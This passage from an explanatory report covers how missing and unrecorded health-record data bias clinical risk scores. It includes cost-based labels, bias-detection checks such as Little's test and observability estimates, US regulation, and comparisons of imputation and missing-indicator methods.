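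Their solution minimizes the waiting time of the racial group that would wait longest, instead of everyone's total waiting time. This removed the gap at a similar overall cost, which the methods that ignored race could not do. The researchers tested the schedules on simulated and real data, so the result shows what a clinic could do, not that this one adopted the method.

Newer models still use inputs that reflect access to care. Medical Economics (2025) describes one whose predictors include earlier missed visits, neighborhood deprivation and distance to the clinic. The strongest predictor was the number of days between booking and the visit. The model's developers suggest that clinics use its predictions to offer high-risk patients earlier appointments, which would help the patients whom overbooking penalizes.

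### Are cost-based scores still in use?

In his written testimony to the Senate in February 2024, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer wrote that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today". He added that many developers still sell predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". But at the hearing he testified that it was unclear whether the product from the 2019 study was still on the market, according to KFF Health News' *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash*.

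In April 2026, the president of value-based care at Conifer Health Solutions, which manages the health of patient populations for more than 250 organizations, defended the practice, writing that better prediction makes projected cost a "practical proxy for clinical severity". *Finding the Right Five Percent* (Bacaj, 2026) recommends using projected cost to find members whose annual costs will probably reach six figures, so that nurses can help them before they get worse.

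Bacaj argues that doctors and organizations document illness very differently, while expected cost remains strongly correlated with how complex a patient's illness is. The first point is fair, and the same weakness affects a count of chronic conditions. But the 2019 study also found that cost and illness were highly correlated, and the score was still biased. This is because the correlation can be strong overall while one group consistently costs less at the same level of illness. Bacaj gives no figures on whether that happens with the scores she describes, and doesn't mention race or access to care.

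Nobody seems to know how common cost-based scores are. The best national survey of American hospitals asks what they use predictive models for, but not which outcome the models predict. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive models within their health record systems in 2024. Among those hospitals, about 87 percent used them to identify high-risk outpatients, up from 78 percent a year earlier. This use includes programs like the one in the 2019 study, but some of the models probably predict hospital stays or other outcomes instead of cost.

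Of the hospitals with predictive models, 74 percent had evaluated at least some of them for bias, and 57 percent had evaluated all or most. About half of the hospitals surveyed responded, and those that did may be more careful than the rest. Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reports that hospitals were less likely to evaluate models used for billing or for choosing outpatients for follow-up than models for clinical care.

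A large program in Maryland uses a different label. Primary care practices there receive risk scores from the Hilltop Institute, a research organization in the state, and CRISP's *Multi-Payer Prediction Tools Overview* (2026) reports that the scores are updated monthly for 2 million residents. According to Hilltop's *Hilltop Prediction Tools FAQs*, one score ranks patients by their risk of an avoidable hospital event and another by their risk of hospital care for severe complications of diabetes. These outcomes resemble the avoidable-cost label in the 2019 experiment, which selected a larger share of Black patients than the total-cost label did but a smaller share than the chronic-conditions label. They still count only people who reach a hospital, although someone in a diabetic emergency is more likely to get care than someone who needs a specialist appointment.

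## How can a developer or hospital detect the bias?

A hospital that wants to know whether a risk score favors people who already get care usually has only its own records to check it with. It can find warning signs in those records, but it needs outside data to measure how many cases they miss.

### Checks that need only the record

A developer or hospital can compare how often clinicians test patients who seem equally ill but belong to different groups. An analyst estimates each patient's risk from what the clinician knew before deciding on the test, such as age, symptoms and vital signs, then compares the groups' testing rates among patients with similar estimates.

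| Apparent risk | Tested, group A | Tested, group B | Positive tests, group A | Positive tests, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| Medium | 30% | 20% | 8% | 13% |
| High | 60% | 45% | 20% | 28% |

At medium and high risk, clinicians tested group B less often, which suggests undertesting. Group B's tests were also positive more often, so clinicians may have waited for clearer signs of illness before testing those patients. The higher positive rate doesn't prove this, because it is an average over everyone tested. A group with more very sick patients will have a higher rate even if clinicians use the same threshold for everyone.

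The check is weakest for patients who appear to be at low risk. Apparent risk comes from the record, so a sick person with a sparse record looks healthy, and the decision not to test them looks sound. In the low-risk row, the testing rates are equal, and only the higher share of positive tests in group B suggests a problem. Gaps in testing can also have innocent causes that the record doesn't show, such as a patient declining the test or having it at another hospital.

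An analyst can also train a model to predict whether a value was recorded, using the rest of the record. If the model does no better than chance (an AUC of about 0.5), nothing in the record explains the gaps. If it does well, the inputs it relies on suggest a reason. Insurance and distance to the clinic suggest access to care, while fever and a fast heart rate suggest illness. The UK Biobank researchers used a similar model to estimate which people with diabetes would have it recorded.

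An AUC of 0.5 doesn't mean the gaps are harmless, because clinicians may have ordered tests based on how ill patients looked without recording that impression. A high AUC doesn't mean the recorded data explain all of the gaps either. The check therefore can't separate values missing at random (MAR) from values missing not at random (MNAR).

### Little's test

The statistician Roderick Little published the standard test of whether values are missing completely at random (MCAR) in 1988. It groups patients by which values they have and checks whether the groups' averages differ by more than chance would allow. The test statistic is

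d² = Σⱼ nⱼ (ȳⱼ − μ̂ⱼ)ᵀ Σ̂ⱼ⁻¹ (ȳⱼ − μ̂ⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of patients with missing-data pattern *j*, ȳⱼ holds their average recorded values, μ̂ⱼ holds the averages estimated for all patients, and Σ̂ⱼ measures how much the values vary and move together. If the data are MCAR, d² follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. Its degrees of freedom are the number of recorded variables in each pattern, added up over the patterns, minus the total number of variables.

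Suppose a hospital knows the age of all 1,000 patients and the cholesterol of 600. The 600 have an average age of 58, the other 400 have an average age of 45, and the standard deviation of age is 15 years. With only two patterns, the test comes down to comparing the two average ages. The overall average is 52.8, so

d² = (600 × 5.2² + 400 × 7.8²) / 15² ≈ 180.

With one degree of freedom, chance would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so the cholesterol values are not missing completely at random.

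Rejecting the hypothesis that values are missing completely at random (MCAR) rarely reveals anything new about health records, since doctors don't order tests at random. With hundreds of thousands of patients, the statistical test will reject MCAR over differences too small to matter. It also can't show whether age explains all of the missing values or whether people with high cholesterol were more likely to get tested than others of the same age. A result that isn't significant doesn't prove MCAR either. If tested and untested patients had the same average age, the data would pass, even if doctors had tested mostly people with high cholesterol.

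Little's test and models that predict missing values don't work on silent gaps, because a diagnosis column has no empty cells to analyze. An analyst can instead study whether clinicians ordered the relevant test, but only for diagnoses that depend on a specific one.

### Why the record can't show that data are missing not at random

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients. Clinicians tested 600 of them for a disease and found 90 cases. Nobody knows how many of the other 400 have it. The table shows three possibilities.

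| Share of untested patients who are ill | Total cases | Share of ill patients tested | Share of healthy patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 110 | 82% | 57% |
| 15% | 150 | 60% | 60% |
| 25% | 190 | 47% | 63% |

In the top row, clinicians were good at choosing whom to test, so ill patients were more likely to be tested. In the middle row, testing was unrelated to illness, and the missing results are MCAR. In the bottom row, ill patients were less likely to be tested, as might happen if poverty both made people sick and kept them away from the clinic. The missing results are MNAR in the top and bottom rows.

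The hospital's record is the same in all three scenarios: 600 tests, 90 positive results and 400 blanks. No statistical test run on that record can therefore tell them apart. Without further assumptions, the hospital knows only that it has between 90 and 490 cases.

More data about the patients narrow the problem but don't remove it. The hospital could split the patients by age, sex and past diagnoses, but the rate of illness among the untested patients in any subgroup would still be unknown. In 2008, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proved more generally that for any model in which values are missing not at random (MNAR), there is a model in which they are missing at random (MAR) that fits the recorded data equally well.

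### Sensitivity analysis

An analyst who can't learn the missing rate can try a range of values and report which values change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis, and it is unrelated to a model's sensitivity.

Suppose the 1,000 patients above are group A. Group B also has 1,000 patients, but clinicians tested only 300 of them and found 45 cases. The recorded rates are 9 percent in group A and 4.5 percent in group B, so group B seems to have half the risk. If 5 percent of the untested patients in both groups are ill, group A has 110 cases and group B has 80. If 15 percent are ill, both groups have 150 cases.

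The analyst can also keep the assumed illness rate among group A's untested patients at 5 percent and raise the rate for group B's. The groups' risks are equal when about 9.3 percent of group B's untested patients are ill, because 45 + 0.093 × 700 ≈ 110. Above that rate, group B has the higher risk. Since 15 percent of group B's tested patients were ill, 9.3 percent among the untested is quite possible, and the hospital shouldn't rely on the finding that group B has a lower risk.

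The same method works for individual predictions. An analyst trains a model on tested patients, uses it to estimate the risk of untested ones, and then multiplies or divides the odds by a fixed factor. If the model predicts 12 percent for an untested patient, doubling the odds gives 21 percent and halving them gives 6 percent. For a measurement such as blood pressure, the analyst can add a fixed amount, such as 5 mmHg, to each estimate.

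A hospital can test a model's performance in this way too, but it has to guess how many cases there are among untested patients and what share of them the model flags. Suppose a model flags 72 of the 90 known cases in group A, a sensitivity of 80 percent, and a quarter of the cases among untested patients. Its true sensitivity is 70 percent if there are 20 cases among untested patients and 58 percent if there are 60.

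Sensitivity analysis doesn't show which value is right. If the analyst allows every possible value, few conclusions will hold. The range to test has to come from clinicians' judgment or from studies elsewhere, such as UK Biobank, where the rate of unrecorded diabetes differed widely between white and non-white participants.

### Why an audit by group can pass a biased model

Hospitals that check a model for bias usually compare its predictions with recorded outcomes in each racial group, sex or age band. If the model learned from the same kind of recorded outcomes, the audit contains the same error as the model and so does not detect it.

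The next table uses the earlier example of 2,000 people to compare the model trained on recorded diagnoses with one that predicts the true risk, which is the same in both groups.

| | Well-served group | Underserved group |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rate used in the audit | 16% | 10% |
| Prediction of the model trained on records | 16% | 10% |
| Error according to the audit | 0 points | 0 points |
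| Prediction of the accurate model | 20% | 20% |
| Error according to the audit | 4 points too high | 10 points too high |

The audit passes the biased model and fails the accurate one. If a hospital then recalibrated the accurate model to its own data, it would halve the underserved group's predicted risk and introduce the bias the audit was meant to catch.

In Yan's simulations, the more biased model looked better on recorded outcomes. She notes that this may contradict other researchers' advice to check calibration in subgroups. She compares the problem to unmeasured confounding in studies of cause and effect, where the analyst also has to make an assumption that the data can't confirm.

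These audits are still worth running because they can find errors that are visible in the records, such as poor predictions for a group with few patients in the training data. They are more useful if the hospital checks the model against an outcome other than the one it was trained on. The cost-based score in the 2019 study looked accurate until the researchers compared it with chronic conditions and blood pressure.

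### Checks that need outside data

Outside data can come from surveys like the one in All of Us, blood tests like those in UK Biobank, or insurance claims.

A hospital can run a small version of the UK Biobank study by offering a test to a random sample of its untested patients. If it tested 100 of the 400 untested patients in the earlier example and 5 were ill, the 95 percent confidence interval for the illness rate would run from about 2 to 11 percent. If 15 were ill, it would run from about 9 to 23 percent. Even 100 tests would barely separate the two possibilities. The result would also be misleading if the people who declined were sicker than those who accepted.

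Linking hospital records to claims requires identifying information and permission to use it, which many hospitals don't have. Yan's dissertation offers a way to use claims without linking them, and the claims don't have to come from the hospital's own patients.

Her method estimates observability. If every recorded event is real,

observability = P(*S* = 1 | *Z* = 0) / P(*Y* = 1 | *Z* = 0),

where *Z* = 0 means that the patient is in the hospital's data. The top of the fraction is the hospital's recorded rate. The bottom is the true rate among the hospital's patients, which Yan estimates from claims (*Z* = 1).

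The claims can't supply that rate directly, because their patients may be healthier or sicker than the hospital's. Yan therefore pools the two data sets and trains a model to predict *e*, the probability that a patient with given characteristics comes from the claims. Each claims patient then gets a weight of (1 − *e*) / *e*, so those who more closely resemble the hospital's patients count for more.

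Suppose half of the patients in the claims data are old, compared with 80 percent of the hospital's patients. In the claims, 30 percent of old patients and 15 percent of young patients go back to hospital within a month, an average of 22.5 percent. Weighting old patients by 1.6 and young ones by 0.4 to match the hospital's age mix raises the average to 27 percent. If the rate in the hospital's own data is 21.6 percent, its observability is 21.6 / 27, or 80 percent. Without the weights, the estimate would have been 96 percent, and the hospital would have thought its records were nearly complete.

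### How well the method works

Yan tested the method on simulated data, with 5,000 patients in the hospital data and 5,000 in the claims data. Each patient had one characteristic that affected only the outcome, one that affected only which data set they were in, and one that affected both. She set the true observability at 100, 80 or 60 percent, varied how similar the two groups were, and repeated each setting 500 times.

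When the weighting model included the characteristic that differed between the groups and affected the outcome, the average error was close to zero and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time, even when the groups were very different. When the model left it out, the errors grew as the groups became less alike, and the intervals often missed the true value. The method therefore requires both data sets to record the characteristics that differ between them and affect the outcome. An analyst can't check that every such characteristic has been included.

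Yan then applied the method to readmission within 30 days among patients with kidney failure who needed dialysis. In the United States, Medicare covers these patients at any age, so its claims should include their readmissions to any hospital. She compared 5,564 stays at Duke University Health System between 2015 and 2022 with 53,009 stays in North Carolina claims from 2014 to 2018. The weighting used 270 characteristics, including age, sex, race, length of stay and groups of diagnoses.

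| | Readmitted, Duke records | Expected rate from weighted claims | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 25.1% | 27.4% | 0.916 |
| Men | 24.8% | 25.3% | 0.980 |
| Women | 25.6% | 30.5% | 0.839 |
| Non-Hispanic White | 23.6% | 29.5% | 0.799 |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 25.8% | 26.8% | 0.926 |
| Hispanic | 15.1% | 26.3% | 0.572 |

Overall, Duke's records appear to miss about 8 percent of readmissions, with a confidence interval of 2 to 13 percent. Without weighting, the claims rate was 30.5 percent, and the estimated share of missed readmissions would have been 18 percent.

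The gap between men and women was statistically significant. If a model trained on these records could distinguish men from women, a predicted risk of 25 percent would correspond to a true risk of about 26 percent for men and 30 percent for women. An ordinary audit would not detect this, because the recorded rates for men and women are almost the same.

The results for race and ethnicity are less certain. The Hispanic estimate is based on 93 stays and about 14 recorded readmissions, and its confidence interval runs from 0.31 to 0.84. The figure of 0.926 for Black patients doesn't match the rates beside it, since 25.8 / 26.8 is 0.96. Yan may have transposed two digits, in which case the gaps between Black patients and the other groups are slightly larger than she reports. Either way, Duke's records captured readmissions of Black patients more completely than those of White patients.

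There is also reason to doubt the gap between men and women. In the unweighted claims, men had the higher readmission rate (31.3 percent, compared with 29.7 percent for women), and weighting reversed the order. The gap therefore depends on the weights, which depend on diagnosis codes that the two sources seem to use differently. For example, 39.2 percent of Duke stays had a code in the group for essential hypertension, compared with 0.8 percent of stays in the claims. Dialysis patients in the same state are unlikely to differ that much in health, so at least part of the difference probably comes from coding. Yan's method assumes that both sources record characteristics the same way. She chose billing codes because they should be consistent, but this difference suggests they are not.

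The claims and the Duke stays also cover different periods, so if readmissions fell after 2018, the method would count the fall as missing data. The confidence intervals leave out uncertainty in the claims because Yan resampled only the Duke stays.

Yan also compared patients who lived near the hospital with those who lived farther away. The estimates were 0.964 and 0.872, but the difference was not significant. The claims had no information on where patients lived relative to Duke, so she used the same expected rate of 27.4 percent for both groups. Like her earlier example, this assumes that distance doesn't affect how often people are readmitted.

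The method suits readmissions because an insurer gets a bill for nearly every hospital stay. It would work less well for diabetes, because claims also lack diagnoses that no doctor has made. Yan suggests that clinical trials and large research cohorts could serve as the outside source, though they may define and measure characteristics differently from a hospital. Her method also estimates only how many events are missing, not which patients had them.

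### Simulating poor access to care

A developer without outside data can delete part of the record and see how the predictions change. Emily Getzen and Qi Long did this with real health records for *Mining for Equitable Health* (2023), as they describe in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. They simulated different amounts of missing data to mimic different levels of access to care, then trained models to predict future diagnoses.

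The models performed poorly for patients with less access to care, and missing data harmed predictions more for Black patients than for white patients. The researchers report strong disparities for hypertension and diabetes, but the interview includes no figures on how large they are.

Getzen and Long's main point about method is that entries in a record tend to go missing together. Someone who never sees a doctor about diabetes will have no diagnosis, no insulin prescription and no blood test. They argue that methods that ignore such links underestimate the harm. Suppose patients with diabetes have all three entries, and each entry has a 30 percent chance of being deleted. If the deletions are independent, only 2.7 percent of patients (0.3³) lose all three, and the model can still recognize diabetes in most of the others from what remains. If the entries disappear together, 30 percent of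 patients lose every sign of the disease.

A hospital could run a similar test on a model it has bought. It would take full patient records, delete whole visits and everything recorded at them, and count how many high-risk patients the model no longer flags. The results depend on how realistic the deletions are, and patients with full records may differ from people who rarely see a doctor. The test measures how much the model depends on full records, but not how many of the hospital's patients have sparse ones.

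### What the rules require

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A rule published in the Federal Register (2024) applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", which include both software and paper tools such as triage flowcharts (Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*). Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of the protected characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

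The American College of Radiology wrote that the government's enforcement plans had become less clear after the government removed online guidance and reorganized the health department. In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the parts of the rule that extended it to gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. That includes the section on decision support tools.

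The rule only partly covers informative presence bias. Insurance, income and distance from a clinic are not protected characteristics. The duty to identify a tool doesn't apply if it uses only past visits and postcode, even though those inputs can distinguish racial groups. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool. The rule also doesn't require a particular test for bias, so a hospital could rely on an audit against recorded outcomes.

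Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required companies that sell certified health record software to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool it includes, such as its intended patients, its training data, how the company validated it and its known risks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a rule finalized in October 2026 removes this requirement from December 28, 2026, along with the companies' duty to manage the tools' risks. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which runs the certification program, argued that clinicians rarely opened the information and that the burden on companies discouraged investment. Most commenters opposed the change, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee such tools.

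The information could have shown a hospital where to look for bias, for instance if the company had trained the model only on patients with frequent visits. It would not have shown how many diagnoses the training data missed. Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts.

Researchers who publish prediction models have stricter standards, though they are not law. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist of 27 items, they should explain how they handled missing data, whether they prepared the data similarly across sociodemographic groups, and whether the method of assessing the outcome was consistent across those groups. The last item is the most relevant to this bias, because recorded diagnoses don't measure the outcome consistently when groups have different access to testing. But a paper can meet the checklist just by reporting the inconsistency.

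PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging the quality of prediction model studies by their participants and data sources, predictors, outcome and analysis. The original 2019 version already included a question about whether researchers determined the outcome in a similar way for everyone. By that standard, a study that counts only readmissions to the same hospital should get a poor rating for its outcome if some groups are more likely to go elsewhere, even if its AUC is high.

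## Do imputation and missing indicators correct for missing measurements?

Most prediction models need a value for every input, so developers have to handle gaps in the record. One option is imputation, which fills each gap with an estimate. Another is a missing indicator, an extra yes/no input that marks whether anyone recorded the value. Both deal with missing inputs, such as a blood test that nobody ordered, but missing diagnoses in the label need other methods.

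How well imputation and missing indicators work depends on what the data are for. Researchers who study whether a drug lowers blood sugar need an accurate estimate of the size of its effect. A hospital that wants to know who will become ill needs an accurate risk for each patient, and some methods that give wrong estimates of effects can still predict very well.

### Correcting estimates of an effect

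People who see doctors frequently get more diagnoses, so two conditions can look related when they aren't. *Detection Bias in EHR-Based Research on Clinical Exposures and Dementia* looked for this in 228,392 participants in UK Biobank and All of Us. People newly diagnosed with various other conditions were more likely to be diagnosed with dementia soon afterwards, but most of these associations weakened with time. The study suggests that contact with doctors explains why the associations were stronger early on. Early dementia could also produce this pattern by sending people to the doctor, where other conditions are diagnosed first.

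The simplest correction is to compare people who have the same number of visits. Suppose 20 percent of people have depression, whether or not they have asthma. Doctors diagnose 90 percent of the cases among frequent visitors and 50 percent among everyone else. Eighty percent of people with asthma visit often, compared with 30 percent of people without it.

| Recorded depression | With asthma | Without asthma |
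|---|---|---|
| Frequent visitors | 18% | 18% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 10% |
| All | 16.4% | 12.4% |

Overall, people with asthma seem to have about a third more depression. Among people who visit equally often, the difference disappears.

In this example visits create an association where none exists, although *How and when informative visit processes can bias inference* concluded that they can't. The results differ because Goldstein and colleagues simulated how often doctors measured a biomarker, while here a doctor has to see the patient to diagnose the outcome at all. Their advice to design studies with some visits that don't depend on illness, such as routine annual check-ups, still applies.

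Adjusting for visits can also introduce bias, because use of health care is a collider. If depression makes people visit more, asthma would seem to protect against depression among frequent visitors, just as gout seemed to protect against arthritis in the rheumatology clinic. Weiskopf and colleagues warn that researchers who reuse health records often select patients by their use of care without noticing. Adjustment therefore helps when visits lead to diagnoses but can mislead when illness leads to visits, and health records contain both situations.

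Another correction gives more weight to visits that were unlikely to happen. Suppose a clinic has two groups of 100 patients. The first has an average glycated hemoglobin of 9 percent and an 80 percent chance of visiting each quarter, and the second has an average of 7 percent and a 20 percent chance. The true average is 8 percent, but the clinic records 80 results around 9 and 20 results around 7, which average 8.6. If each result is weighted by one divided by the chance of the visit, results from the first group get a weight of 1.25, those from the second get a weight of 5, and the average returns to 8.

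Kalia, Saarela and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of marginal structural models under irregular visits and unmeasured confounder*, use weights like these to study the effect of glucose-lowering drugs on people with diabetes. They divide time into equal intervals and treat an interval without a visit as a missed one. A patient's visit weight at interval *t* is

∏ⱼ P(*V*ⱼ | part of the history) / P(*V*ⱼ | full history),

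multiplied over all intervals up to *t*, where *V*ⱼ shows whether the patient came in interval *j*. The "part" leaves out whatever changes over time and affects both the visits and the outcome, and the top of the fraction keeps the weights from becoming extreme. A similar weight corrects for how doctors choose treatments.

The visit weights work only if the recorded history explains why people come and everybody has some chance of coming. Kalia and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for diabetes because guidelines tell patients how often to return. They are less reasonable for someone who stays away because of cost, unless the record shows that reason. Weighting also cannot represent a person who never comes, because there is no result to weight.

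Joint models instead estimate the visits and the outcome together, linking them through a hidden trait for each patient, such as frailty, that makes a person both sicker and more likely to visit. This accounts for causes the record doesn't contain, but only if the hidden trait behaves as the model assumes. *Mixed‐effects models for health care longitudinal data with an informative visiting process* sets out such a model, compares several approaches in simulations, and applies them to data from a trial of care for chronic kidney disease.

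In *Longitudinal studies that use data collected as part of usual care*, Farzanfar, Abumuamar and colleagues (2017) reviewed published studies and noted that methods for reducing the bias exist but are rarely used. They could not tell in advance whether researchers didn't need the methods or didn't know about the problem.

### Two kinds of risk

A missing value can itself be useful in a prediction model. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts severe brain injury from whether the patient takes blood thinners. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to say what medication they take, so an injury is more likely when the answer is unknown.

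They distinguish two risks that a model could predict for this patient. Let *X*ₒ be the recorded inputs and *R* the pattern of recorded and missing inputs.

- The missingness-unconditional risk is P(*Y* = 1 | *X*ₒ). It uses the recorded values and ignores the pattern. If the medication is unknown, it is the average risk of all patients.
- The missingness-conditional risk is P(*Y* = 1 | *X*ₒ, *R*). It uses the pattern too. If the medication is unknown, it is the average risk of patients whose medication is unknown.

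The missingness-conditional risk uses more information, so the best possible prediction of it is at least as accurate on average. It is also easier to estimate, because the training data include patients whose medication was unknown and record which of them had a brain injury. A model can learn their risk without anyone finding out what they were taking. This works whatever the reason the values are missing, including when they are missing not at random (MNAR), as long as the outcomes are known.

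The missingness-unconditional risk needs more. Suppose *X*₁ is a test result that is sometimes missing and *X*₂ is age, which is always recorded. The risk of someone with a given result and age is

P(*Y* | *X*₁, *X*₂) = P(*Y*, *R* = 1 | *X*₁, *X*₂) + P(*Y*, *R* = 0 | *X*₁, *X*₂),

where *R* = 1 means that somebody recorded *X*₁. The last term describes people who have that test result but whose result nobody recorded. No data exist on them, so an analyst has to make an assumption, usually that the values are missing at random (MAR).

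A method can be biased for estimating effects and still predict as well as possible. If an analyst drops every patient with a missing value, the relationship they find between cholesterol and heart disease may be wrong for the population, because doctors chose whom to test. But the model will predict risk correctly if the hospital uses it only for patients with complete records, because it was trained on patients selected in the same way.

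### What an indicator does for patients who could not get care

The missingness-conditional risk is the right average for everyone with the same gap, but patients can have the same gap for different reasons.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients. Doctors test 600 of them, and 15 percent of those later have an event such as a heart attack. Of the 400 untested patients, 5 percent have an event. These 400 are 300 who are well, with a risk of 2 percent, and 100 who could not get care, with a risk of 14 percent. Nothing in the record distinguishes the two groups.

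A developer could treat the 400 untested patients in three ways. The first is to train a model on the tested patients and fill in each missing result with one drawn from their results, which gives the untested patients an average risk of 15 percent. The second is to ignore whether patients were tested and give the untested the average risk of all 1,000 patients, 11 percent, which is the missingness-unconditional risk here. The third is to add an indicator for a missing result, which gives them 5 percent, the missingness-conditional risk.

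| Risk given to the untested | Error for the 300 who are well | Error for the 100 without care | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13 points too high | 1 point too high | 5.08 |
| 11% | 9 points too high | 3 points too low | 2.52 |
| 5% | 3 points too high | 9 points too low | 1.08 |

The last column adds up the squared difference between predicted and true risk for all 400 patients. The indicator is clearly the best choice by this measure, but it puts the risk of the 100 patients without care at little more than a third of its true value. The squared error for those 100 rises from 0.01 in the top row to 0.81 in the bottom row. If the hospital offers extra care to everyone with a predicted risk above 10 percent, ignoring the pattern would bring in all 400 untested patients. The indicator would bring in none of them, although the 100 without care will have 14 of the group's 20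 events.

The indicator would pass a calibration check, since 20 of 400 patients is exactly 5 percent. Adding more patients would not help either, because the model still could not distinguish the two groups.

The model does better if the record contains even a rough sign of poor access. Suppose that 70 of the 100 patients without care have a canceled appointment on file, as do 30 of the 300 who are well. The model can then assign a risk of 10.4 percent to patients with a cancellation and 3.2 percent to the rest. Of the 100 patients without care, 70 now get a risk fairly close to their true one, and the other 30 get an even lower one than before.

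### Methods for missing inputs

Sisk and colleagues sorted their 36 articles into eight approaches. In 24 of the articles, the method was to add either missing indicators or some summary of how often staff measured the patient. With an indicator, the model has the form

logit P(*Y* = 1) = β₀ + β₁*X* + β₂*Z* + γ*R*,

where *X* is the input that may be missing, *Z* is an input that is always there, and γ is how much having a recorded value changes the log-odds. The developer still has to put some number in place of a missing *X*. Indicators are cheap and easy to explain, but they can double the number of inputs.

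Pattern submodels are separate models for patients with different gaps. For the same two inputs, they are

- logit P(*Y* = 1) = β₀₁ + β₁₁*X* + β₂₁*Z* if somebody recorded *X*, and
- logit P(*Y* = 1) = β₀₂ + β₂₂*Z* if nobody did.

The indicator model assumes that *Z* has the same effect in tested and untested patients. If *Z* is age, ten more years add the same amount to the log-odds in both groups. Pattern submodels drop this assumption, so they can learn, for example, that being untested is reassuring at 30 and worrying at 80. Their weakness is that some patterns may have only a few patients, since ten inputs that may each be missing can produce 1,024 patterns.

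Multiple imputation makes several copies of the data, often ten or twenty, and fills the gaps in each copy with slightly different plausible values predicted from the other inputs. The developer trains a model on each copy and averages the predictions. If the values are missing at random and the models are right, this gives the missingness-unconditional risk. Catoire and colleagues prove that multiple imputation can also give this risk under a somewhat weaker condition, in which the chance that a value is recorded may also depend on the outcome. Developers can combine multiple imputation with missing indicators to estimate the missingness-conditional risk instead.

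Developers can also impute each missing value once and then train a flexible model, an approach known as impute-then-regress. In theory, almost any imputation works, even replacing every missing value with zero. A flexible model, such as a set of decision trees, can learn that patients with a cholesterol of exactly zero have their own level of risk, so the zero works like an indicator. A simple linear model can't do this, because it treats the zero as a very low cholesterol. Some tree-based models need no imputation because they treat "missing" as its own value.

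Decay models, which are for repeated measurements such as those in intensive care, move the last recorded value toward the average as time passes. If a patient's last glucose reading was 180, the average is 110 and the difference halves every day, the model uses 145 after one day and 127.5 after two. This makes sense when staff stop measuring because a patient has recovered. For a patient who was discharged and could not afford to come back, the model would fill in values that suggest a recovery nobody observed.

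Joint models for prediction resemble those for estimating effects. In the version that Sisk and colleagues set out,

logit P(*Y* = 1) = β₁*Z* + β₂*U* + β₃*V*,

where *U* is the patient's hidden tendency to have high values of *X* and *V* is a hidden tendency that affects how often staff measure it. The model estimates both from the recorded values and the pattern of measurement. Related models assume that the patient moves between hidden states, from stable to deteriorating, and infer the state partly from how quickly staff repeat their measurements. These models are slow to fit and hard to explain to users. Sisk and colleagues cite two comparisons in which joint models predicted little better than simple summaries, such as an average or the highest value.

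All of these methods except multiple imputation without indicators let the pattern of measurement affect the predicted risk. That pattern may reflect illness or poor access to care, and none of the methods can separate the two unless other information in the record does.

### How much do indicators improve predictions?

Catoire and colleagues tested their theory in simulations with two inputs, one of which could be missing. They simulated five mechanisms for the missing values and raised the share missing from 0 to 70 percent. Pattern submodels and multiple imputation with indicators came close to the best possible accuracy under all five. Multiple imputation without indicators did so only when values were missing at random, and it was less accurate than the other two methods when the pattern of missing values carried information about the outcome.

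The results on real patients were much worse. The researchers predicted severe injury among 678 people who arrived at a trauma center in Bordeaux after high-speed accidents, using age, altered mental status, a clotting disorder and whether the patient needed oxygen. Of these patients, 147 (21.7 percent) had a severe injury. Missing data were informative, because severe injury was more common among the 121 patients whose need for oxygen nobody recorded (40 percent) than among the others (18 percent). Staff may have less time to fill in the record when a patient is badly hurt. Laboratory tests usually show the opposite pattern, because doctors order them more often for sick people.

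They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a severe injury, 0 for none), so a lower score is better.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Pattern submodels | 0.165 |
| Multiple imputation | 0.228 |
| Multiple imputation with indicators | 0.299 |
| For comparison, 21.7% for everyone | 0.170 |
| For comparison, 50% for everyone | 0.250 |

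On the trauma data, the pattern submodels did best but hardly beat giving every patient the same prediction. Multiple imputation with indicators, which had matched them in the simulations, did worse than predicting a 50% probability for everyone. Catoire and colleagues think this is because their model had no interactions between the indicators and the other inputs. That seems too small a flaw to explain the result. A logistic regression rarely does much worse than a constant prediction on patients like those it was trained on, so the researchers may have misapplied the imputed models. The trauma results are therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

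Indicators did slightly better in a larger comparison. In *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025) predicted bloodstream infections caused by central lines, which are catheters placed in large veins. They used 30,862 catheter episodes from 2012 and 2013 at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, 970 of which led to an infection. Each day, the model used 21 inputs to estimate the risk of infection in the next seven days. The researchers randomly split the data 100 times, each time training on two-thirds and testing on the rest. They also ensured that each method could fill in missing values for a single new patient, as a hospital would need.

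The highest average AUCs for three of the methods were:

- 0.782 for missing indicators with a fixed value in each gap
- 0.776 for filling gaps with the median or the most common value
- 0.768 for regression imputation, which predicts each missing value once from the other inputs

Indicators also took the least computing time and had the best overall accuracy on every day, even compared with more elaborate methods such as multiple imputation and random forests. Adding indicators to the other methods generally improved them, but the best combination reached only 0.783.

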